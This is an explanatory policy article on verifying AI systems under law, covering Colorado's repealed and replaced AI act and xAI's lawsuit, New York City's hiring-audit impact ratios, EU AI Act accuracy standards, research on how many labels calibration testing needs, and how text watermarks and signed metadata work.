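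NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 describe how an organisation should manage risk, but neither sets a maximum difference in outcomes between groups. A company might therefore have qualified for the presumption with complete files but no figures on how its system treated different groups, unless a court read the annual review as requiring them. The reporting duty also gave deployers a reason not to test closely for discrimination, because they had to report only what they discovered.

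### From signature to lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. He worried that a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation and competition. Within a month, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it.

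Attempts to amend the act in 2025 failed, and a special session that August only postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) attributes the delay to businesses' concerns about the act's complexity and their own readiness.

xAI, which was already challenging California's training-data law, sued Colorado on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the act compelled the company to express the state's views, regulated business outside Colorado and was unconstitutionally vague. On vagueness, xAI asked who has to "perceive" a trait for the definition to apply, how an unlawful "impact" differs from unlawful "treatment", and how far back "historical discrimination" goes. That last phrase came from an exemption for widening a pool of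 applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Part of this criticism is weak, because "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and courts apply it to drivers and doctors without a numerical limit. The word "unlawful" also tied the definition to existing discrimination law, which judges have interpreted for decades.

xAI was on firmer ground when it argued that adjusting a model to avoid discrimination has no "logical end point", so a developer cannot tell when it has done enough. This is a real difficulty for a general-purpose model like xAI's Grok, which customers can use to screen job applicants or process mortgage documents. As Lum and colleagues found, a low bias score on one task does not predict a low score on another. xAI also warned that developers might overcorrect. Gao and colleagues' finding that some recent models slightly favour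 Black applicants makes that plausible, although no Colorado duty was in force when developers built those models.

On April 24 the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules. The department objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups, yet exempted some discrimination intended to advance diversity. It predicted that deployers would adjust their software until the differences disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). On this view, companies that could not show they had avoided unlawful discrimination would aim for equal group results, which they could measure.

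No court has ruled on these arguments. On April 27 a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause the case and barred Weiser from enforcing the act. The order also covers violations of any replacement passed in the same legislative session, up to 14 days after a ruling on the injunction that xAI planned to seek. As of mid-November xAI had not filed its request for the injunction. The request is due within 28 days of the state adopting final rules.

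### What the new law drops and keeps

Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (never in force) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
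| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | No |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Include how the developer evaluated the system for discrimination | Cover intended uses, types of training data and known limitations |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes |
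| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons for it and how the system contributed | A description of the decision and of the system's role, within 30 days |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If "technically feasible" | If "commercially reasonable" |
| Records | Impact assessments, for at least three years | Whatever is reasonably necessary to show compliance, for at least three years |
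| Protection for companies | Presumption of care; defence for those who follow a framework | 60 days to correct most violations, until 2030 |

The old act would have required an employer to tell a rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision. The new one instead requires the employer to describe the software's part in the decision and, on request, identify the software, its version and the kinds of personal data it used. An applicant could learn all of that without finding out why the employer rejected them.

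Human review is now the main safeguard against a bad automated decision, but it's hard to verify. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and must "not default to the system output". Suppose the records show a reviewer agreed with the software in 98 of 100 cases. The reviewer may have checked each case carefully and found that the software was usually right, or may have approved its recommendations with little checking. An employer could test this by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewer caught, but the act doesn't require it.

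The act confirms that applicants can sue developers and deployers under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and it divides fault between them. Complying with the act is no defence in such a suit. The act also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

### Two readings of the repeal

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, sees the new act as a retreat. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticizes the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements" and notes that individuals cannot sue under the act itself. It also objects that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt.

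The law firm Goodwin takes a more favourable view in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, which says the new version is "far from gutting" the old protections and notes that it removes exemptions for banks. The new version still exempts many health-care decisions and treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate state insurance law. Goodwin thinks companies may keep testing for bias because they can no longer pass their liability on by contract.

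That is plausible for a large vendor with much to lose. But it depends on people bringing discrimination claims, which is hard for rejected applicants who don't know why they were rejected or how the software treated other people.

The bill's sponsors had support from both civil-rights groups and the technology industry. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records a Senate hearing on May 5 where the witnesses in favour included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association. The state's chamber of commerce and Consumer Reports, a consumer group, asked for amendments, and no witness is listed as an opponent. After two years of delay, some civil-rights groups may have preferred a weaker law that would take effect. In Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence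 Consumer Protection Law*, a supporter of the 2024 act had praised it for providing "some basic information and safeguards", and SB26-189 still requires much of that information.

The difficulty of verifying non-discrimination was probably a secondary reason for the repeal. Polis's reservations in 2024 were about innovation and competition, and businesses complained about complexity. Federal pressure came too late to explain why Colorado's leaders wanted changes, since they had announced a revision in June 2024, seven months before President Trump returned to office. It may better explain the timing, since legislators who had failed to agree on changes throughout 2025 passed a new law within three weeks of the Justice Department's intervention.

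Along with the duty that was hard to check, the legislature removed requirements that an inspector could easily have checked, such as having a risk programme. This suggests that cost mattered more than verification. If verification had been the main obstacle, the legislature could have chosen a metric and kept the impact assessments. But the difficulty of verification can also raise costs, because a company that cannot tell when it has done enough may pay for more lawyers and testing than it needs, or leave the market.

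The argument over cost continued while the Colorado Attorney General's Office wrote the detailed rules. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for October 26. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the draft rules cover when software "materially influences" a decision and what meaningful human review requires.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw noted that this promise would not bind the office. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan 2026) still gave January 1 as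 the starting date.

Enforcement might be modest even without the court's order. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Under the law, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

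The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose that a tool screens 1,200 applicants and recommends 443 of them for an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.95 |
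| White women | 500 | 180 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.63 |

Auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, according to the website AI Audits USA. This "four-fifths rule" comes from 1978 federal guidelines on employment tests. In the example, the tool recommends 34.2 percent of all women and 39.7 percent of all men, a ratio of 0.86. The ratio for Black applicants compared with White applicants is 0.83. Both are above the threshold, and a ratio below 0.80 appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the city requires.

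The ratio is uncertain when a group is small. With only 100 Black women in the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 0.44 to 0.89, so the tool's long-run ratio for them could be above 0.80. The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

When a tool gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss disparities near the top of the scale. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, women could be as likely as men to score above the median and still get very few interviews.

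A second auditor with the same data could repeat these calculations and get the same numbers. Nobody could have guaranteed that for an impact assessment in Colorado. But the impact ratio compares only selection rates. The hiring software in the previous section's example would have a ratio of 0.40, even though its recommendations were equally reliable for both groups.

Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose the results of a prescribed proxy test but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. An applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the published ratio would be useful evidence.

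### Why a missing audit proves little

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers had published the audit report and the notice to applicants. The investigators also recorded what the search was like for a prospective applicant. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 percent, and notices from 13.

Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one and decide that the law doesn't apply. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside a résumé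 and an interview can say it does none of these things, and nobody outside the company can easily check.

The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If only 18 did, the rate was 100 percent, and if 200 did, it was 9 percent.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.80. Most hiring tools may select groups at similar rates, but Wright and colleagues suggest that the pattern may also arise because employers with bad results can drop the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it. Published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the study as joint work with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that the law was falling short of its goals.

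### The audit of the enforcers

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

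Among 32 companies that both offices reviewed, the department found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 cases of possible non-compliance, AI Audits USA reports. The reviewers disagreed this widely even though they only had to decide whether a company had published what the law required, not measure bias. The department had particular trouble catching violations when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted.

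DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations and committed to looking for violations more actively. In April 2026, RiskTemplate still described tougher enforcement as upcoming.

Better enforcement would help most if the department could find out which employers use a covered tool, for example by requiring every large employer to declare its hiring software. Colorado may find this easier. Its new law covers any software output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, and the draft rules would presume such an influence in some circumstances. Crenshaw wants the state to narrow that presumption.

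### Illinois and Texas: effect and intent

Two other state laws that took effect on January 1, 2026 differ on whether discrimination must be intentional. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions when it has the effect of illegal discrimination. Goodwin contrasts this targeted ban with Colorado's wider scope. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it states that unequal effects alone do not prove intent. Statistics such as impact ratios can therefore be much more important evidence in Illinois, although its law does not specify a metric. A claim in Texas would depend on evidence of purpose, such as emails and design documents, and a company whose model picked up an unintended bias would not break the ban. The Texas rule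 is easier for companies to comply with, but it doesn't address the accidental bias that most of the tests in the previous section are meant to detect. The Illinois rule does, which may expose it to the objection that the Justice Department raised against Colorado's first act.

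## Accuracy and robustness: Europe's missing standards

New York City put its bias calculation in its own rules, but the EU usually leaves such details to standards bodies. Its product laws state in general terms what a product must achieve, and engineers on standards committees then write the tests.

EU law, for example, bars toys for children under three from having parts that a child could choke on. Under the matching standard, inspectors use a cylinder about 3 cm wide, and any loose part that fits inside it fails. Two inspectors with the same toy will get the same result. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standard, but if they do, their toy gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirement unless someone shows that it doesn't.

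The AI Act uses the same method for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and those who follow it get the presumption, but only for the requirements it covers.

### An "appropriate" level

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Robustness means that a system keeps working despite errors, faults and unexpected conditions, though the Act requires systems to be only as resilient "as possible". Cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, such as an image altered to fool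 the system.

The article gives no figures, so the provider has to judge what level of accuracy its product needs. A tool that misses 5 percent of the tumours on chest X-rays might be appropriate as a second opinion but unacceptable as the only reader.

In paragraph 2, legislators acknowledged that the methods for measuring accuracy and robustness are unfinished. The paragraph requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods, but sets no deadline. Providers must achieve the outcome required by paragraph 1 even if no one develops a way to test for it.

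### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. They gave the work to JTC 21, the joint committee that is also drafting the standard on bias. In September 2024 they reported significant delays. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that reflected the final Act. The new request covered ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity listed separately, and set a deadline of August 31, 2025, ten weeks away.

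The toy cylinder tests the product itself, but the Commission's request also allows "process-based" specifications. On accuracy, the Commission asks for standards that require providers to select metrics and levels, declare them, and measure them reliably. A company selling software that screens job applicants could therefore pick its own metric and target, and comply by documenting that the software reached the target. The standards may set metrics and levels for particular kinds of system "where justified", but the request doesn't require them to.

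The request also ties the standards to the "state of the art", which it defines as what the field accepts as good practice, and which need not include experimental research. That is sensible for a standard that thousands of companies may use, but it means the committee does not have to invent a test where none exists.

### What the committee has delivered

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the plan also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. At the committee's November meeting, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue standards", according to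 CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

The first standard came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers quality management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to control its own work. It became a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, praised the quality management standard EN 18286 for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An inspector can verify that a company has a procedure for testing accuracy and follows it, but the company's product, such as a tool for reading X-rays, may still miss too many tumours. This standard probably came first because companies in other industries have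 had quality management standards for decades and the committee did not need a new way to measure AI.

The other standards were still drafts in July, when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed their progress.

| Subject | Status on July 10, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved, awaiting publication |
| Risk management | Public consultation until July 30 |
| Cybersecurity | Public consultation until July 30 |
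| Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | Public consultation until August 20 |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments under review |
| Bias; data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| General accuracy and robustness | Not on the list |

So two of the three properties in Article 15 had no general draft on the list three weeks before the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

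Outsiders have had trouble following the work. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The finished texts should be easier to obtain, because the EU's Court of Justice found in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. But a published threshold is hard to assess without knowing why the committee chose it and who argued for a stricter one.

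### Why the EU moved the deadline

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys, it moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. It also gave providers of existing systems until December 2026 to start marking AI-generated output.

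Missing standards were the main official reason for the delay, but not the only one. The preamble to the European Union's regulation says that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up supervision and the arrangements for assessing systems. Cooley calls the late standards the main reason for moving the first of the two dates.

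The Commission had proposed that the rules begin to apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the rules will apply even if there is no standard for accuracy. If there is none, the Commission could write its own "common specifications", but it would face the same technical problems as the committee.

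*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date does not change that. Extra time does help if the committee is merely slow.

The delay also affects which systems the rules cover after the deadline. Cuatrecasas notes that a provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without having to meet the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without having to meet Article 15.

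### How many labels does a test need?

The official explanation is that the missing tests are unfinished work, but Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that some of them are subject to a mathematical limit. The paper is about calibration. A calibrated X-ray tool is right, for example, 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident. To check this, a tester needs the correct answers, called labels, for a set of examples. For X-rays, these ideally come from radiologists.

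The calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Wang's formula for how precisely anyone can measure it is

*d* = (*L* × *e* / *m*)^(1/3)

Here *d* is the margin of error, *m* is the number of labels, *e* is the share of examples the model gets wrong, and *L* limits how sharply the gap can change with confidence. Solving for *m* gives *m* = *L* × *e* / *d*³, so halving the margin of error takes eight times as many labels.

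The cube comes from a trade-off in the number of bins. The tester sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each one. In a wide bin, overconfidence at one end can cancel underconfidence at the other, which causes an error of about *L*/*B* with *B* bins. Narrow bins hold few examples each, so chance causes an error of about √(*e* × *B* / *m*). The best number of bins makes the two errors equal, and solving for *B* gives the formula. Wang proves that no other method does substantially better with randomly drawn examples.

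In Wang's worked example, the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, the tester wants a margin of 2 percentage points, *L* is 1, and the test must cover ten groups of patients, the smallest making up 5 percent of the total. If the tester can choose which examples to label, *d*² replaces *d*³ in the formula.

| Step | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for one group | 0.05 / 0.02³ = 6,250 | 0.05 / 0.02² = 125 |
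| Sample that contains that many from a 5 percent group | 125,000 | 2,500 |
| Multiplied by ten groups | 1,250,000 | 25,000 |

Three large public collections of chest X-rays together contain about 707,000 labelled images, so Wang concludes that the test with random examples is infeasible.

The last step in the table is a mistake, or at least a very wasteful way to run the test. A single random sample of 125,000 X-rays contains about 6,250 from every group that makes up 5 percent of patients, and more from larger groups. One image of a 70-year-old woman counts towards both the women and the over-65s. Checking ten groups at once creates more chances for one estimate to be off, so it requires a somewhat larger sample, but not one ten times larger. The three collections hold more than five times as many X-rays as the 125,000 in that single sample.

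The formula describes how the number of labels grows, but only up to a constant. Wang sets that constant to 1 in the worked case, so the real requirement could be several times higher or lower. Wang also calls the settings illustrative, and the AI Act prescribes neither a 2-point margin nor ten groups.

The theory also assumes that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence, that the labels are correct, and that the examples are a random sample of the cases the system will be used on. The last two assumptions are doubtful for the X-rays, because software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports and all three collections come from American hospitals. Even with 707,000 images, a European regulator might lack a good test set for patients in Portugal.

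### Choosing the examples

Testers who choose which examples to label need fewer labels because they can work in two stages. They first use a few labels at each level of confidence to find out whether the model is over- or underconfident there, then use the rest to measure the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Wang tried this with three language models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. With 2,000 labels, the error in the measured gap was below 1 percentage point for all three.

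According to Wang, the infrastructure for such testing does not yet exist at scale. For X-rays, testers would need a large store of unlabelled images, a way to run the provider's model on them and record its confidence, and radiologists to label the images the tester picks. Someone would have to pay for this and settle the privacy questions, but it requires no scientific breakthrough.

Accuracy, which Article 15 names explicitly, is easier to measure than calibration. In Wang's figures for MMLU, the margin of error for calibration is more than four times the margin for accuracy. To estimate a 5 percent error rate to within 2 points with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 460 labelled images per group, or a random sample of about 9,200 if the smallest group is 5 percent of patients.

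Wang's summary of the theory, "better models are harder to audit", holds only if the regulator demands a finer margin as the model improves, for instance one equal to the error rate itself. With a fixed margin of 2 points, the formula requires fewer labels for a better model, since *m* shrinks along with *e*. Demanding a finer margin is reasonable when someone needs to distinguish one error in a thousand cases from two, but a regulator enforcing a fixed minimum level doesn't need that precision.

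Another of Wang's results that bears on Article 15 is that no method can measure calibration without correct answers, even if the tester uses another AI model as a judge. A perfectly calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can give the same answers with the same confidence, so the tester needs the correct answers to distinguish them. This rules out letting a model grade itself. The need for correct answers is less of an obstacle if the judge is accurate enough on the subject to supply reliable labels, though a human would still have to check a sample of them.

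Calibration can be harder to check in systems that work in several steps, such as an AI agent that plans a task and then carries it out. In the worst case, the number of labels needed multiplies with each step, so ten steps with an *L* of 2 would take 1,024 times as many as one. A provider can avoid this by checking only whether the final result is right. That test needs the same number of labels however many steps the system takes, but it won't show which step went wrong.

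Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, but even a good audit goes out of date. Wang calculates how long an audit remains valid by dividing its margin by the rate of calibration drift. If a hospital buys new scanners and the calibration error starts to grow by half a point a month, an audit with a 2-point margin remains valid for four months.

### A certificate modelled on aviation

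Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a way to define "appropriate" numerically. They start from aviation, where the rules allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Under their scheme, the regulator sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer must then show by sampling that the system stays below that rate.

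For the second stage they use a published tool called RoMA, which doesn't need access to the inside of the model. Given a photo of a pedestrian that a car's braking system recognises correctly, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare or noise. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and uses the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many photos and calculates a margin of error.

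On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for researchers to calculate the exact answer, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of that answer. The estimates can also be accurate when the scores do not follow a normal distribution. In a test that added random typing errors to the input of language models, the scores often failed the normality check, but RoMA came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer in two cases where it was known. Levy and Perl accept that no formal guarantee is possible when the scores are not normally distributed.

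Their braking example asks for far more precision than that. It borrows the aviation limit of one failure in a billion, and an error of 0.17 points is more than a million times larger than that limit. On a normal curve, an event that rare lies six standard deviations from the average, where a few thousand samples cannot show whether the real scores still follow the curve. The margin of error is no easier to achieve. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of samples needed for a given precision:

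*n* = ln(100) / (2 × *t*²)

for a margin of *t* with 99 percent confidence. If *t* is one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 billion billion photos, which would take some 73,000 years at a million photos a second. Levy and Perl present the case as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real braking system.

Modest targets require a much smaller *n*. With a margin of 1 percentage point, *n* is about 23,000, which a carmaker could manage. A regulator could therefore use such a certificate for systems where an error rate of a few percent is tolerable, but not for a car that has to brake on its own.

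The certificate would also cover only part of Article 15. It measures whether small, random changes make the system change a correct answer to a wrong one. Because gRoMA starts from photos that the system already classifies correctly, it doesn't count pedestrians the system misses in an ordinary photo. Levy and Perl also exclude conditions outside the range the regulator chose and deliberate attacks, which Article 15 covers under cybersecurity.

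The first stage is the more useful half of the proposal, and it needs no new science. Someone with authority has to decide how many missed pedestrians or wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable. Regulators may hesitate to publish such a number because it means admitting that some people will be harmed. Without it, though, a test can measure an error rate but not show whether that rate is "appropriate".

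### Can a test predict anything without a theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar, Perl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that no amount of testing can do what the Act expects. They compare AI with cars and drugs. Regulators crash a car at 50 km/h and conclude that it would also protect its passengers at 30 km/h, because physics explains how force depends on deceleration. For drugs, theories about body weight and dose help researchers decide which patients to include in a trial. In both cases, a causal theory connects the test to untested situations.

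There is no such theory for deep learning, the method behind all current language models, because these models pick up whatever patterns in the data are useful. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's test set, all the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" gets full marks, then answers a child who asks for bomb-making instructions without using that word. Real models have made similar mistakes. One learned to treat any text containing "cat" as a contradiction.

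They conclude that it is currently impossible to know whether a test set "regardless of its size" indicates future behaviour. That goes too far, because a random sample supports predictions without any causal theory. Doctors gave patients aspirin for over 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and a trial at any point in that time could have shown that it does. If the regulator tested the toy on requests drawn at random from real children's conversations, some of the dangerous requests would lack the word "help" and the toy would fail. The rule of three would then apply to toys that pass, for children who talk like those in the sample.

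The argument is much stronger for new conditions. A crash test at 50 km/h supports a conclusion about a crash at 30 km/h, but an X-ray tool's results on one hospital's scanner don't support any firm conclusion about its accuracy on another's. Without a theory that predicts how accuracy changes between scanners, the tester has to sample again at the second hospital. A European standard could therefore set an accuracy threshold for a named task and population, such as detecting tumours in adults' X-rays from certain types of scanner. It could provide little assurance of robustness to conditions that nobody has sampled.

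Stanovsky and colleagues also answer the objection that regulators could just build better benchmarks from real use. Developers adjust their models until they pass, so the models come to rely on quirks of the test, even when the questions are hidden. A regulator can limit this by drawing new examples for each test, but that makes every test more expensive because experts have to label them.

Stanovsky and colleagues don't trust tests, so they would ban AI from acting on its own in high-risk uses, however well it scores, and require a person to approve each decision. For low-risk uses, they suggest warning labels like those on cigarettes. Human approval would catch some errors that no test had covered. But the researchers acknowledge that the person may become a "rubber stamp". A regulator would have as much trouble detecting that as Colorado will with its human reviewers.

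## Output that can be recognised as AI-generated

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark their AI systems' output so that it can be recognised as machine-made. This ought to be easier than making a system accurate, because the provider can mark everything the system produces, while accuracy depends partly on the world the system has to describe.

The article covers systems that generate audio, images, video or text. Providers must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to new systems, and since December 2 to systems that were already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent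 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

A system that only helps with standard editing is exempt. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, points out that the Act does not define such help. Correcting the grammar of a letter that a person wrote would probably count as such help.

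### Signed metadata

An image generator can attach a note to a picture file stating that AI made the picture. The software computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters a pixel, and signs the hash and the note with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has since edited the picture or the note. The main industry standard for such notes is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

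An outsider can repeat this check, and forging the signature without the secret key is impractical. But the note is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels without it, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading, resizing or converting a file can also destroy it. Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry the note.

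### How a watermark gets into text

A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, the software shifts the colours by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector can find. In text, the provider has to put the watermark in the model's choice of words.

Software generates text from a model's token probabilities by picking each token at random, with likely tokens picked more often. Several tokens would often be acceptable. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", where the reader would not care which.

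In the best-known watermarking scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens, usually four, before each new token is chosen. It uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists change at every step, so the same word may be green in one sentence and red in the next. The model can still write a red token if no green one makes sense.

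A detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model. If each list holds half the vocabulary, a person who has never seen the lists will use about as many red tokens as green ones. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2)

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones, and *z* is the number of standard deviations above what chance would produce. In Puccetti's example, a watermarked passage had 72 green tokens out of 100 and scored (72 − 50) / 5 = 4.4, above the usual threshold of 4. A person would reach 4.4 by luck about five times in a million. A similar passage without a watermark had 51 green tokens out of 91 and scored 1.15.

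Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, uses several lists. With three lists, the model draws eight candidate tokens. The first list eliminates four, the second eliminates two more, and the third decides between the last two. The candidates are drawn from the model's own probabilities, so the scheme never selects a word the model could not have produced without it. Google tried this on some Gemini users and found no significant difference between their ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

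As with the canaries that publishers can hide in their texts, the random secret lets the tester calculate the false positive rate.

### Why short passages give weak evidence

The formula also explains why watermarks work badly in short texts. Suppose each token of a watermarked text has a 72 percent chance of being green.

| Length in tokens | Typical number of green tokens | Typical score | Watermarked passages that reach a score of 4 |
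|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 2.2 | About 2% |
| 50 | 36 | 3.1 | About 13% |
| 100 | 72 | 4.4 | About 70% |
| 200 | 144 | 6.2 | About 99% |

The share of green tokens is the same in every row, but 18 out of 25 is much weaker evidence than 144 out of 200. A fair coin lands heads at least 18 times in 25 tosses about 2 percent of the time. If a teacher lowered the threshold to 2.2 to catch short answers, the detector would also flag about one honest pupil in 50.

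A watermark is also harder to detect in a proof, a piece of code or a list of dates, because the model has little freedom in choosing tokens. If only 60 percent of the tokens are green, a typical passage needs 400 tokens to reach a score of 4, compared with 83 tokens at 72 percent.

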